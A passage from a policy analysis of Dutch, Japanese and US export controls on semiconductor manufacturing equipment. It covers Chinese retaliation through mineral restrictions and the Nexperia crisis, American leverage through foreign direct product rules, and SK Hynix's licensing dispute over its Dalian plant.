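ASML responded the same day with its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), which said that the company would need licences to ship its most advanced immersion systems and that it expected no material effect on its finances. ASML was the company most affected by the governments' understanding, but six weeks after they reached it, ASML had not yet received an exact definition of "most advanced", according to TechSpot's *The Netherlands says it will join the US in restricting chipmaking-tool exports*.

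The definition came on 30 June, in the Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). From 1 September, exporters would need a licence to send any of six kinds of equipment out of the EU:

- lithography machines that meet the revised resolution formula and have an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less
- pellicles for EUV, the thin films that protect the patterned plate from dust
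- machines for making those pellicles
- machines that deposit certain metals one atomic layer at a time, to set the voltage at which a transistor switches
- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at low temperature
- machines that fill very narrow gaps between metal wires with insulating material, without leaving holes

The licence requirement also covers specially designed parts and the software and technology for developing, making or using the equipment. Applicants must tell Dutch customs who will receive the goods and who will finally use them. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it later for foreign or security policy reasons. Officials expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, from very few companies.

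Schreinemacher justified the order on national security grounds in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). In the explanatory note to the regulation, officials mention weapons of mass destruction and advanced military systems but not China. She had already called the measures "country-neutral" on 21 April, when she replied to MPs' questions about a newspaper report that China had warned the Dutch cabinet.

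### The Japanese ordinance

Japan published its list sooner. Nishimura announced 23 items on 31 March 2023 and opened a public consultation that ran until 29 April. METI issued the final ordinance on 23 May and it took effect on 23 July, according to METI's outline of the amendment (2023). Eleven of the items are deposition machines, four relate to lithography, three to etching, three to cleaning, one to annealing (heat treatment) and one to inspection.

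The Japanese government didn't need a vote in parliament to adopt the controls. Japan's foreign trade act only establishes that some exports need a licence. A cabinet order lists the broad categories, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical details. The cabinet order already had a category for chipmaking equipment, so METI only had to add items to the ordinance. It raised the number of controlled kinds of equipment from 10 to 33, according to a law firm's client note, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023).

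At his 31 March press conference, published by METI, Nishimura acknowledged exchanging views with the United States and the Netherlands but denied that Japan was following the American rules. He said that he had no particular country in mind and that the measure was a control rather than a ban, as Japan would allow exports as usual if officials saw no risk of military use. The licence requirement does apply to every destination, but the procedure varies. According to a 2023 summary of the draft amendment by CISTEC, a Japanese export control association, exporters can use simpler bulk licences for 42 countries and territories. These are the Wassenaar members other than Japan and Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. For about 160 others, including China, exporters generally need a licence for each sale. Nakagawa and colleagues note one exception, a bulk licence for sales to a single customer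 with whom the exporter already does regular business.

Nishimura had some grounds for saying that the Japanese measure differed from the American one. According to CISTEC, a single Japanese entry covered more than 95 per cent of the deposition equipment that the United States had listed in October 2022, and the other ten deposition entries covered machines that were not on that American list. Hyuga and Furukawa, in *Japan tightens exports of chip gear*, called the selection broader than expected and put the number of affected companies at about ten. The United States added many similar machines to its own list in October 2023, when both allied rules were already in force, so the allies restricted exports of some items before the United States had a matching entry for its own exporters.

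The published lists are also evidence that officials had worked closely together. Both allies control machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide with an insulator whose dielectric constant is below 3.3. Both use a K of 0.25 in the lithography formula, and both describe the silicon-growing machines in nearly the same words. The lists probably came out of the technical talks Swanson described, although the Dutch could have copied these details from the Japanese draft, which had been public since March.

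The Japanese and Dutch controls did not match completely. Japan set no overlay limit in 2023, so its entry covered immersion machines generally, while the Dutch entry covered only the more accurate ones. Nikon therefore needed a licence for some kinds of machine that ASML could ship without one under Dutch law. In July 2024 METI revised the thresholds of seven of the 23 items, including the one for immersion lithography, citing a level playing field as the reason in its explanation of the 2024 amendments (2024).

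### How the allied rules compare with the American ones

The table compares the two allied texts with the October 2022 rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Entity List, in the fifth row, is the US government's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 to 21 October 2022, in stages | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
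| Items | Eleven types of advanced machine; other equipment too if the buyer's factory makes advanced chips | Six types of equipment, with parts, software and technology | 23 types of equipment, with software and technology |
| Countries named as targets | China | None; licence needed for all exports outside the EU | None; licence needed everywhere, with simpler procedures for 42 destinations |
| Servicing | US citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including through services | No separate rule; licence needed to export listed parts, software and technology | No separate rule; licence needed to export software and technology for using listed machines |
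| Chinese firms named | 28 organisations already on the Entity List, for which BIS widened controls on foreign-made goods | None | None |
| Published policy on applications | Presumption of denial, with an exception for some foreign-owned factories | Case by case | Approval if officials see no risk of military use |

The most important difference is in the second row. BIS controls ordinary equipment according to what the buyer's factory makes, while the two allied rules control listed machines. Suppose SMIC's 14-nanometre factory wants an etching machine that could make either old or new chips. Lam Research needs a US licence to sell it and will almost certainly not get one. Tokyo Electron needs no licence under the 2023 ordinance unless that model is among the 23 items.

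That is backfilling, which both allies had reportedly promised to prevent. The promise may have covered only the advanced machines, most of which Japan did put on its list. Or the governments may have planned to handle other sales through private guidance to companies, or left the problem for later talks. The published rules are consistent with all three explanations. They also omit the distinction between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories that Allen and Benson expected, although Dutch and Japanese officials could apply one when deciding on licences.

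### What stayed secret

The existence of the understanding became public in less than a day. Japan published the items to be controlled after nine weeks, and the Netherlands did so after five months. The items could hardly have stayed secret, because exporters cannot comply with licence requirements they haven't seen.

The governments have not published their promises to each other. Outsiders do not know what the Netherlands and Japan received in return, whether the commitments have an end date, or whether one government must consult the others before changing its rules. Much of the licensing policy is also unpublished. The Dutch and Japanese regulations require exporters to ask for permission but give only general grounds for granting or refusing it. When ASML told investors in March 2023 that it foresaw no material effect, it relied partly on "our expectation of the Dutch government's licensing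 policy". If the Dutch had promised Washington to refuse nearly all applications to export to Chinese chipmakers, the regulation would not have shown it.

The governments could have had some of this secrecy at Wassenaar, where proposals and discussions are confidential, as Schreinemacher noted in her March letter. A wish for private talks therefore does not by itself explain why they went elsewhere. But Russia would have taken part in those discussions, and the promises most likely to anger China were about whom to refuse exports, which Wassenaar leaves to each member.

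## Fear of Chinese retaliation, and whether secrecy reduced it

The Dutch and Japanese governments wanted silence about the January 2023 understanding more than the American government did. Allen and Benson of CSIS thought the White House would have loved a signing ceremony, but gave one up because it took the allies' wish for secrecy seriously. The leaks fit this account. *Europe in the New World of Export Controls* (Duchâtel 2023), an article for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, says that they all came from the American side, while the Dutch seemed mainly to want to keep a low profile.

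The allies probably reasoned that a document signed by three ministers in Washington would have given Beijing a date, a text and a list of signatories to punish, and that Chinese leaders would have found such a public step awkward to ignore. The separate Japanese and Dutch rules named no country, so Beijing could treat them as two technical measures if it preferred not to react.

A later Chinese threat gives this reasoning some support. During the 2025 tariff dispute, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against any country that made a deal with the United States at China's expense (Tan 2026, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*). The threat concerned trade deals, but a signed agreement on chipmaking equipment would also have fitted that description.

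### What the allies had to fear

China had cut off minerals to Japan once before. In 2010, after a clash in disputed waters of the East China Sea, it temporarily stopped exporting rare earths to Japan, which are used in strong magnets and other products. *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reports that the stoppage shook Japan's electronics industry and threatened the world's supply of high-power magnets. Japan then looked for other suppliers and put $250 million into the Australian mining company Lynas in 2011. Yet 63 per cent of its rare-earth metal imports still came from China in 2024, according to CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*.

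Of China's measures, its export licence requirement for gallium and germanium looks most like a response to the understanding itself. China announced the requirement for the two metals, which are used in specialised chips and optical equipment, on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment regulation. It restricted graphite later that year. The gallium and germanium requirement applied to every destination, and Beijing cited national security without mentioning the Dutch or Japanese rules. China may have been responding to the two allies, to the United States or to all three.

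In 2024 China's threats became explicit. The United States wanted Japan to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China and limit the servicing of machines already there. Senior Chinese officials told their Japanese counterparts in several meetings that China would retaliate severely if Japan agreed. Leonard and colleagues learned of these warnings from people familiar with the talks.

Toyota privately told officials in Tokyo that it feared Chinese retaliation would cut off minerals it needs to make cars. Carmakers had no part in the dispute, but they employ far more people than the makers of chipmaking equipment. Toyota is also one of Japan's most important businesses, and it had invested in the chip campus that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was building in Kumamoto. Japanese officials therefore had to consider its worries as well as those of Tokyo Electron, the company with the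 most to lose from the controls themselves.

American officials took the fear of retaliation seriously. Leonard and colleagues report that while officials were threatening to use US law against Japanese exports, they were also working with Tokyo on a plan to secure critical minerals. The Biden administration was confident that it could calm Japanese concerns and reach a deal by the end of 2024. Investors were less sure, and shares in the Japanese equipment maker Disco fell by as much as 3.3 per cent after the report of China's threats.

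### Nexperia and the car plants

China has since seriously harmed companies in both allied countries, though mostly for reasons unrelated to chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to President Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths. Carmakers in Europe and Japan also ran short, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift.

The Dutch had their own crisis that autumn over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Carmakers use Nexperia's simple, cheap chips in airbags, lighting and power systems. The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. By the end of that month the Dutch government had used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, then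 lost his post, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights.

China responded by stopping Nexperia's Chinese operations and subcontractors from exporting. More than 70 per cent of Nexperia's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, Tan writes, so the shortage spread fast. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories would close. Honda stopped production at plants in Mexico, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter. China began to ease the block on 1 November, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in which the United States delayed its ownership rule for a year. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

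The Dutch government has since given up its control of Nexperia, but the company remains divided. Court-appointed officials overseeing it said in November 2026 that Wingtech had in effect separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the group (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for the lost supply. It is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

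### Japan's shortage of yttrium

China also retaliated against Japan over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence and justify a military response. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any purpose that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. It did not specify the items (Chavez 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*), so companies had to guess which shipments were at risk.

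China then added named targets. In February it barred 20 Japanese organisations from receiving any dual-use goods and put another 20 on a watch list for stricter checks, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). In June it added 20 more to each list, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) reports. Chinese trade data showed that China exported no dysprosium or terbium, two metals used in high-performance magnets, to Japan between January and the summer, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

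The shortage of yttrium has been especially severe. China had in effect blocked exports of the metal to Japan since November 2025, two months before the formal ban, according to Наумова (2026), in *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that Japan received 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, and that the price it paid in September was 64 times that of a year before. Equipment makers coat parts of their etching machines with yttrium compounds to protect them from wear by the plasma inside, so a dispute about Taiwan has reached the supply chain for chipmaking equipment. It has also hurt companies that supply China. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese maker of these coating materials, opened a sales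 office in Shenyang in April but said in August that it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China.

Accounts differ on how close Japan is to running out. Japanese officials and traders warned in October that car, defence and chip production might suffer within months. The trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied it, and the chipmaker Kioxia said its production was unaffected so far. Asked about the curbs that month, the Chinese foreign ministry said they were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The ministry did not mention chipmaking equipment.

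### The regulations of April 2026

China has also made retaliation easier to carry out. In April 2026 the State Council, its cabinet, published two sets of regulations, one on supply-chain security and one on what it considers the unlawful use of foreign law outside a country's borders. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says both expand China's legal means of countering foreign sanctions and export controls. Yicai Global's *China Issues First Rules on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* reports that the supply-chain regulations allow the government to ban trade with a foreign country, charge it special fees, or stop Chinese companies from dealing with a foreign firm.

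No single event explains the timing. The State Council issued the supply-chain regulations on 31 March, according to White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations*. Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act two days later, so its introduction cannot have prompted the regulations. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by another law firm, Zhong Lun, mentions the escalation of war in the Middle East as part of the background.

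IO+ reports that under China's new rules, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might therefore violate those rules if it stopped servicing a Chinese factory's machines because of the MATCH Act. A Dutch refusal to license an export from the Netherlands looks less like the use of foreign law abroad, so ASML is probably safer under a Dutch restriction than under an American one. That gives the allies another reason to prefer their own national rules, though not necessarily to keep the agreement behind them secret.

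### Did the silence help?

The table sets each Chinese step beside what came before it.

| Chinese step | What came before | Had the other government acted openly? | About chipmaking equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010: halt to rare-earth exports to Japan | Clash in disputed waters | Yes | No |
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Allied equipment rules and US chip controls | Yes, though the understanding was unpublished | Possibly |
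| 2024: private threats to Japan | Confidential talks on tighter controls | No | Yes |
| December 2024: more limits on minerals | New US chip controls | Yes | Partly |
| April 2025: restrictions on seven rare earths | US tariffs | Yes | No |
| October 2025: block on Nexperia's exports | Dutch seizure of the company | Yes | No |
| January 2026: ban on dual-use exports for Japan's military | Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan | Yes | No |
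| April 2026: two sets of regulations | No single event | Does not apply | Only indirectly |

This record seems at first to support those who insisted on silence. The measures that hurt the two allies most followed public actions or statements by governments, while the January 2023 understanding at first drew only criticism. Three days after the talks ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning condemned the controls but gave no sign of how China would respond, according to the Associated Press's *China accuses Washington of abusing export controls* (2023). When the Dutch announced their plans in March, she said that China "firmly opposes" them and accused "certain countries" of coercing others, CNN reported.

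An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles calls China's response to the Dutch controls "largely cautious" and contrasts it with the more forceful response to the American rules of October 2022. Beijing answered those rules with a case at the World Trade Organization and action against several American companies. But the American rules were also much broader and named China as the target. The United States is China's main rival, so it might well have received harsher treatment even if it had said nothing in public.

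Beijing already knew about the deal. When a Chinese state broadcaster asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about it on 10 February 2023, she attacked America's "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning its use of US law against people and companies abroad (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2023*, 2023). If secrecy helped, it did so by making it easier for Chinese leaders not to respond to a deal they knew about.

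Mao's response is consistent with that, because she blamed Washington and treated the allies as its victims. However, Chinese state media also portrayed the Netherlands as a victim in December 2026, when People's Daily Online presented the MATCH Act, a published American bill, as an attack on Dutch sovereignty. Beijing has an interest in separating the allies from the United States, and it can pursue this whether or not they publish their agreements.

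Much of the caution also continued after the secrecy ended. Both allied lists were public by the end of June 2023, and their meaning was clear to analysts at the Polish think tank OSW, who titled their article *The European front of the war over microchips. The Netherlands joins the anti-Chinese coalition* (2023). If China's gallium and germanium licences were a reply to the allies, they followed a regulation that the Dutch government had to publish anyway. If they were not, Beijing did not retaliate against the published rules either. In both cases, the fact that the text of the January understanding was never published explains little about Beijing's response.

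China also had commercial reasons to hold back. Its chipmakers could still buy many Dutch and Japanese machines, and according to IO+ they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026. Harsh retaliation against the Netherlands might have led the Dutch government to block those sales. The seizure of a Chinese-owned company and a Japanese prime minister's statement about defending Taiwan were also far more provocative than a licensing rule, and either would probably have angered Beijing even if handled discreetly.

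China's means of retaliation grew between 2023 and 2026, which may explain part of the difference between those years. The 2024 talks with Japan are a direct counterexample, because China threatened Japan even though the talks were confidential.

The allies had good reason to fear Chinese retaliation, and secrecy did them little harm at the time, but the evidence that it protected them is weak. Issuing separate national rules that named no country probably helped them more, and they could have done that as members of a standing forum too.

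### Hiding the exposure or sharing it

Duchâtel argued in February 2023 that unless the Dutch made their controls European, they would be vulnerable to Chinese retaliation and would have to face it alone. EU law allowed them to start a procedure for adding an item on their national list to the common EU list. He also found it hard to imagine purely Dutch controls, because EUV machines depend on a network of European subcontractors, many of them in Germany. He saw no sign, however, that the Dutch government intended to make its controls European. Allen and Benson found his case persuasive.

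Tan uses Nexperia to illustrate how a joint response might work. Before China blocked the chips, the United States and its allies would have announced that they would all respond to any such step by restricting goods China could not easily replace, such as machine tools, chemical ingredients and parts for building aircraft. The United States and the EU each buy 15 to 16 per cent of China's exports, so together they could threaten far more harm than the Netherlands could alone. Tan accepts that the threat would deter China only if every member kept to it.

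Secrecy is meant to make retaliation less likely, but it is hard to combine with a joint promise meant to deter Beijing by making retaliation more harmful to China. Governments cannot publicly promise to defend each other over an agreement they refuse to discuss, and a promise Beijing has never heard will not deter it. Because the 2024 US–Japanese talks on minerals were private, they could do little to prevent retaliation against Toyota, though they could have reduced the harm to the company.

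The reply to Duchâtel is that nobody was offering the Dutch a joint promise. The Centre for European Reform's *It's up to the EU to hold back the great tech decoupling* reports that Germany, whose companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, resisted both American requests for controls and the Commission's efforts to move such decisions to Brussels. Germany exported more to China, relative to the size of its economy, than any other EU country, and it held back partly because it feared retaliation (Centre for European Reform, 2024). The German government was therefore unlikely to risk its own country's exports to protect ASML.

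Later events mostly support this reply. In 2023 the G7 set up a platform to coordinate responses to economic coercion. Yet Tan found no coordinated response when China blocked Nexperia's chips two years later. Relief came from a truce between the United States and China. In 2026 the allies again sought help separately. Japanese and American officials met company representatives on 10 September to discuss yttrium, and Japan hoped that large American businesses would press its case. 王 reports that the EU agreed with China in October on a "green channel" for its rare earth supplies.

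Still, Dutch secrecy may partly explain the lack of an offer in 2023, since a government that will not say what it has promised can hardly ask its neighbours to share the consequences. European governments have been readier to act together against the MATCH Act, whose text they can all read. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and that the government would consider countermeasures with the EU if it passed. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) reports that a week later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, standing beside the Dutch prime minister, responded to the US pressure by saying that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic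 pressure".

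## American leverage over each ally

The United States could punish the Netherlands and Japan for refusing to adopt controls, although China could also punish them for agreeing. US law already applied to some foreign-made goods, and American officials could extend it to more of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's exports or offer not to. They could do this one country at a time.

### Why separate talks suited Washington

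A government that refuses an American request on its own faces the full American response. If Japan had agreed to restrict Nikon while the Netherlands held out, US officials could have aimed a new rule at a single Dutch company, and few other governments would have had reason to object. Two governments refusing together would have been harder to punish. Washington would have had to apply its law to two close allies at once while seeking their help against China, and the allies could have prepared a joint response.

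A standing forum makes it easier for allies to refuse together. Its members see the same proposal at the same time and hear one another's objections. If they decide by consensus, as at Wassenaar, a reluctant government can let another member object. In separate talks, each ally has to ask the Americans how far the other will go or find out for itself.

The history only partly supports this argument, which rests on incentives. Washington brought the Dutch and Japanese together for the last round of talks in January 2023, and a joint meeting helped the American side once the allies were nearly ready to agree. A permanent committee would have been riskier for Washington, because the allies could have used it to resist together each time Washington asked for more controls, as it did from the autumn of 2023.

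### The machines the Dutch had left out

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a separate entry for immersion machines between the Dutch overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres and the US limit of 2.4 nanometres, and cut the de minimis threshold for that entry to zero. These machines now needed a US licence if they contained any controlled American content and were going to a factory in China that made advanced chips.

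Section 734.4(a)(3) of the regulations now exempts machines that the exporting country has put on its own control list. BIS explained that it "does not need to impose additional controls" in that case. It kept its claim to control machines shipped from countries that have not listed them.

Japan already qualified for the exemption. A footnote in the BIS regulations records that the Japanese government listed this kind of equipment for all destinations on 23 July 2023. With Nikon's machines exempt, BIS's general rule applied in practice only to ASML, and the rule's lower limit was exactly where the Dutch control stopped.

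On 6 September 2024, the Dutch government announced a new licence requirement that took effect the next day. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to ship the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Newer immersion models, starting with the NXT:2000i, already needed Dutch licences. ASML cited section 734.4(a)(3) of the US Export Administration Regulations, called the step a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances.

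That description is fair about sales, since ASML already needed a licence for the affected shipments. However, Dutch officials regained the power to decide on a Dutch company's exports, and in return the Netherlands adopted a restriction it had left off its own list fifteen months earlier. The control may also have become broader, because the American claim depended on whether the buyer made advanced chips, whereas a Dutch listing like the one of 2023 covers every export of the machine outside the EU.

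The Dutch chose to take responsibility for the restriction, although they could have left these licences to the Americans and told Beijing that the restriction was American. This suggests that the cabinet cared more about controlling licensing than about distancing itself from an unpopular rule. Washington had little reason to worry about the transfer, because BIS could have rewritten the exception if the Dutch had approved sales that the Americans would have refused.

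### The threat of July 2024

In the summer of 2024 Washington threatened to go much further. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported in July that the United States was considering using the foreign direct product rule against Japanese and Dutch companies. The rule would let it claim control over machines that used even the slightest amount of American technology, so the companies could not have avoided the controls by replacing a few American parts.

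Leonard and colleagues report that American officials wanted the Netherlands and Japan to match the original US controls fully, above all by making ASML and Tokyo Electron stop repairing restricted machines already in China, as American companies had to. In a second set of talks, they pressed both governments to match new US measures that BIS was still preparing. One senior official said that the US government preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the foreign direct product rule.

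Some of the pressure on the allies started with American companies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had lost Chinese customers that their foreign competitors could still serve. They suggested warning the allies that allied companies might need more US licences if they kept servicing those customers. Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, both California Democrats, wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August. They opposed another round of controls that only American companies had to obey, and urged officials to use "all forms of leverage available" to bring the allies along. They said they would support tariffs, if necessary, on chipmaking equipment from allied countries that competed directly with American products.

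The allies had a lot of business at stake in China. Matthew Eitel of CEPA wrote that ASML earned nearly half of its second-quarter revenue there, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in the past, and that China accounted for more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the 2024 financial year. After Bloomberg reported the threat, ASML's shares fell by 11 per cent, which took $46.7 billion off its market value, and Tokyo Electron's fell by 7.5 per cent. Applied Materials competes with Tokyo Electron and might have been expected to gain, but its shares fell by 7.8 per cent, probably because investors were worried about a wider crackdown that would hurt the whole industry.

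Eitel called the threat a "stark ultimatum" and warned that it would support the view of the United States as a "bully" that relies too much on applying its law abroad. Unnamed Japanese officials had said they would not comply, and Eitel thought the Dutch might ask the EU to respond with tariffs or limits on American intellectual property. The objections from Tokyo and The Hague are better evidence of coercion than the Chinese foreign ministry's accusation that Washington was trying to "coerce" other countries. Both governments had cooperated before, and the ministry has made the same accusation about nearly every American request to an ally.

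By the end of the month officials had softened their position. RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* reported that a draft would extend the foreign direct product rule but exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than thirty other countries. The draft would cover exports from Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. An American official explained that "effective export controls rely on multilateral buy-in". ASML's shares rose 6.5 per cent that morning, and Tokyo Electron's closed 7.4 per cent higher.

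Japan and the Netherlands had no committee in which to organise a joint refusal, but they resisted at the same time, and the United States made concessions. That counts against the idea that separate talks left the allies helpless. The approaching US election probably helped them, because a threat is weaker if the government making it may soon leave office. Semafor reports that they were reluctant to change their policies before November.

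The threat may have had some effect, though. In early September the Americans still refused to rule the measure out, and the Dutch were planning some limits on servicing. That same week, the Dutch took over licensing of the two ASML models. They had other reasons for both steps, and the dates alone do not show how much the threat contributed.

### The exemptions of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the final rules in December. It complained that Chinese companies had continued to buy foreign machines made with American technology or containing components made with it, so it created two new foreign direct product rules. One covers specified advanced equipment going to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only in transactions involving certain organisations on the Entity List. The law firm Covington counted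 sixteen such organisations, including affiliates of SMIC.

A foreign machine can come under either rule in three ways:

- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- The factory that made it uses major equipment that is itself a product of American technology.
- It contains a component, such as a chip, from a factory that uses such equipment.

The last of these was new, according to Covington, and it gives the rules most of their reach. BIS had found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume every chip had been made with at least one. For example, a Japanese etching machine with no American parts probably meets the test if its control board contains a chip from Taiwan, because the factory that made the chip almost certainly uses American equipment. The same reasoning applies to nearly any modern machine with electronics.

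BIS then exempted 33 countries from most of this: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to multilateral export control bodies such as Wassenaar and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME is semiconductor manufacturing equipment).

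BIS claimed only that all 33 governments could restrict the equipment, not that they had done so. Many of them had no controls like the Dutch or Japanese ones. Wassenaar's members had not agreed to list the machines, but membership now helped a country stay outside an American rule.

To qualify for an exemption, countries outside the 33 must put the machine on their own control list and apply the same licensing policy as the United States. In 2023, they only had to list the machine.

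| US rule | Foreign equipment covered | How a country's exports can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: zero threshold | Immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, for advanced chip production | The country lists the machine |
| December 2024: rule by destination | Specified advanced equipment for China and other embargoed countries | The country is one of the 33, or lists the item and applies the same licensing policy |
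| December 2024: rule by customer | A wider range of equipment for sixteen named organisations | The country is one of the 33; some other partners need US licences only for one class of equipment, and only if they lack equivalent controls |

The exemption depends on the place of export as well as the company, so under the rule by destination, a Dutch company's subsidiary in Malaysia would not qualify when it shipped from there. BIS can also withdraw the exemption on its own. It issued the December rule as an interim final rule that took effect three days before its formal publication, and it could remove a country from the list in the same way. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, a copy of the regulations, shows the list still in force in early March 2026.

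The Netherlands also received a small reward. Covington reports that on the day the rules took effect, BIS made the country eligible for a licence exception available to countries with matching controls. American exporters could then send some sensitive items there without applying for a licence each time.

South Korea was in the July draft but not on the final list, and BIS did not explain why. South Korea is a member of Wassenaar, so by BIS's own criteria the reason would have to be South Korea's legal authority to control the equipment. American officials may also have wanted something from Seoul that they had not yet obtained. South Korea kept at least one concession, since it is among the partners that need US licences for only one class of equipment under the customer-based rule.

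### South Korea's factories in China

Washington had much more direct leverage over South Korea's two big chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix. Both make memory chips in China, in factories equipped partly with American machines. Because those machines are American exports, BIS can block them by refusing a licence and does not need the South Korean government's consent.

SK Hynix was especially exposed. It had agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's factory in Dalian, in north-east China, for $9 billion, and took control shortly before the October 2022 rules, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK Hynix could not move the factory, which makes NAND memory, out of China, and the factory would gradually fall behind without new equipment.

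The permissions have become shorter and narrower since then:

- After October 2022 BIS gave the companies one-year authorisations, which it later called "a short-term bridge".
- In 2023 it expanded SK Hynix's status as a "validated end user", a standing permission to receive American equipment. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, explains that this effectively let the company equip its Chinese plants indefinitely.
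- In 2025 the Trump administration called such permissions a "Biden-era loophole" and revoked them from the end of the year.
- In December 2025 it granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, as The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports.

The annual licences limit quantities and do not cover equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity. Even so, Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines, although their access to Western machines has become harder to predict. Presumably they are using machines they already have or can buy without an American licence.

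SK Hynix now wants to equip empty space at Dalian. It hopes higher output there will help pay for two New York factories that its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to build for about $45 billion. SK Hynix argues that equipping the Dalian space is not an expansion because the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, already exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the company in late October 2026 that he did not want more American equipment to go to China for upgrades or extra capacity.

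The two sides had met nearly ten times since late August, and by early November the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the request. They were still negotiating a separate licence to keep the existing plant running in 2027. Even if Commerce approves the request, the US Treasury would have to waive its restrictions on investment in China, and Treasury officials have said they will wait to see what Commerce does.

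In this case Washington is mostly dealing with a single company rather than a government. The company has to explain its business plans to the officials who decide on its licences. A South Korean industry official told Nam that the problem was difficult "to resolve as a single company".

SK Hynix has some leverage because the Trump administration wants the New York factories. At the August meeting, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Kessler seemed eager to reach a deal, according to a person familiar with the talks. But SK Hynix is offering a large investment in return for permission to use a factory it already owns. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington puts heavy burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Lee adds that Beijing is taking advantage of this. Soon after the Dalian dispute became public,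 the state-run Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

### When a threat is enough

A simple inequality shows how American pressure and Chinese retaliation interact. It is the author's illustration, and the numbers are invented. An ally complies with an American request if

p × L > S + q × R

Here p is the chance that the United States acts against an ally that refuses, and L is what the action would cost the ally. S is the value of the sales the ally gives up by complying, q is the chance that China retaliates, and R is what that retaliation would cost. The left side is the ally's expected cost of refusing, and the right side is its expected cost of complying.

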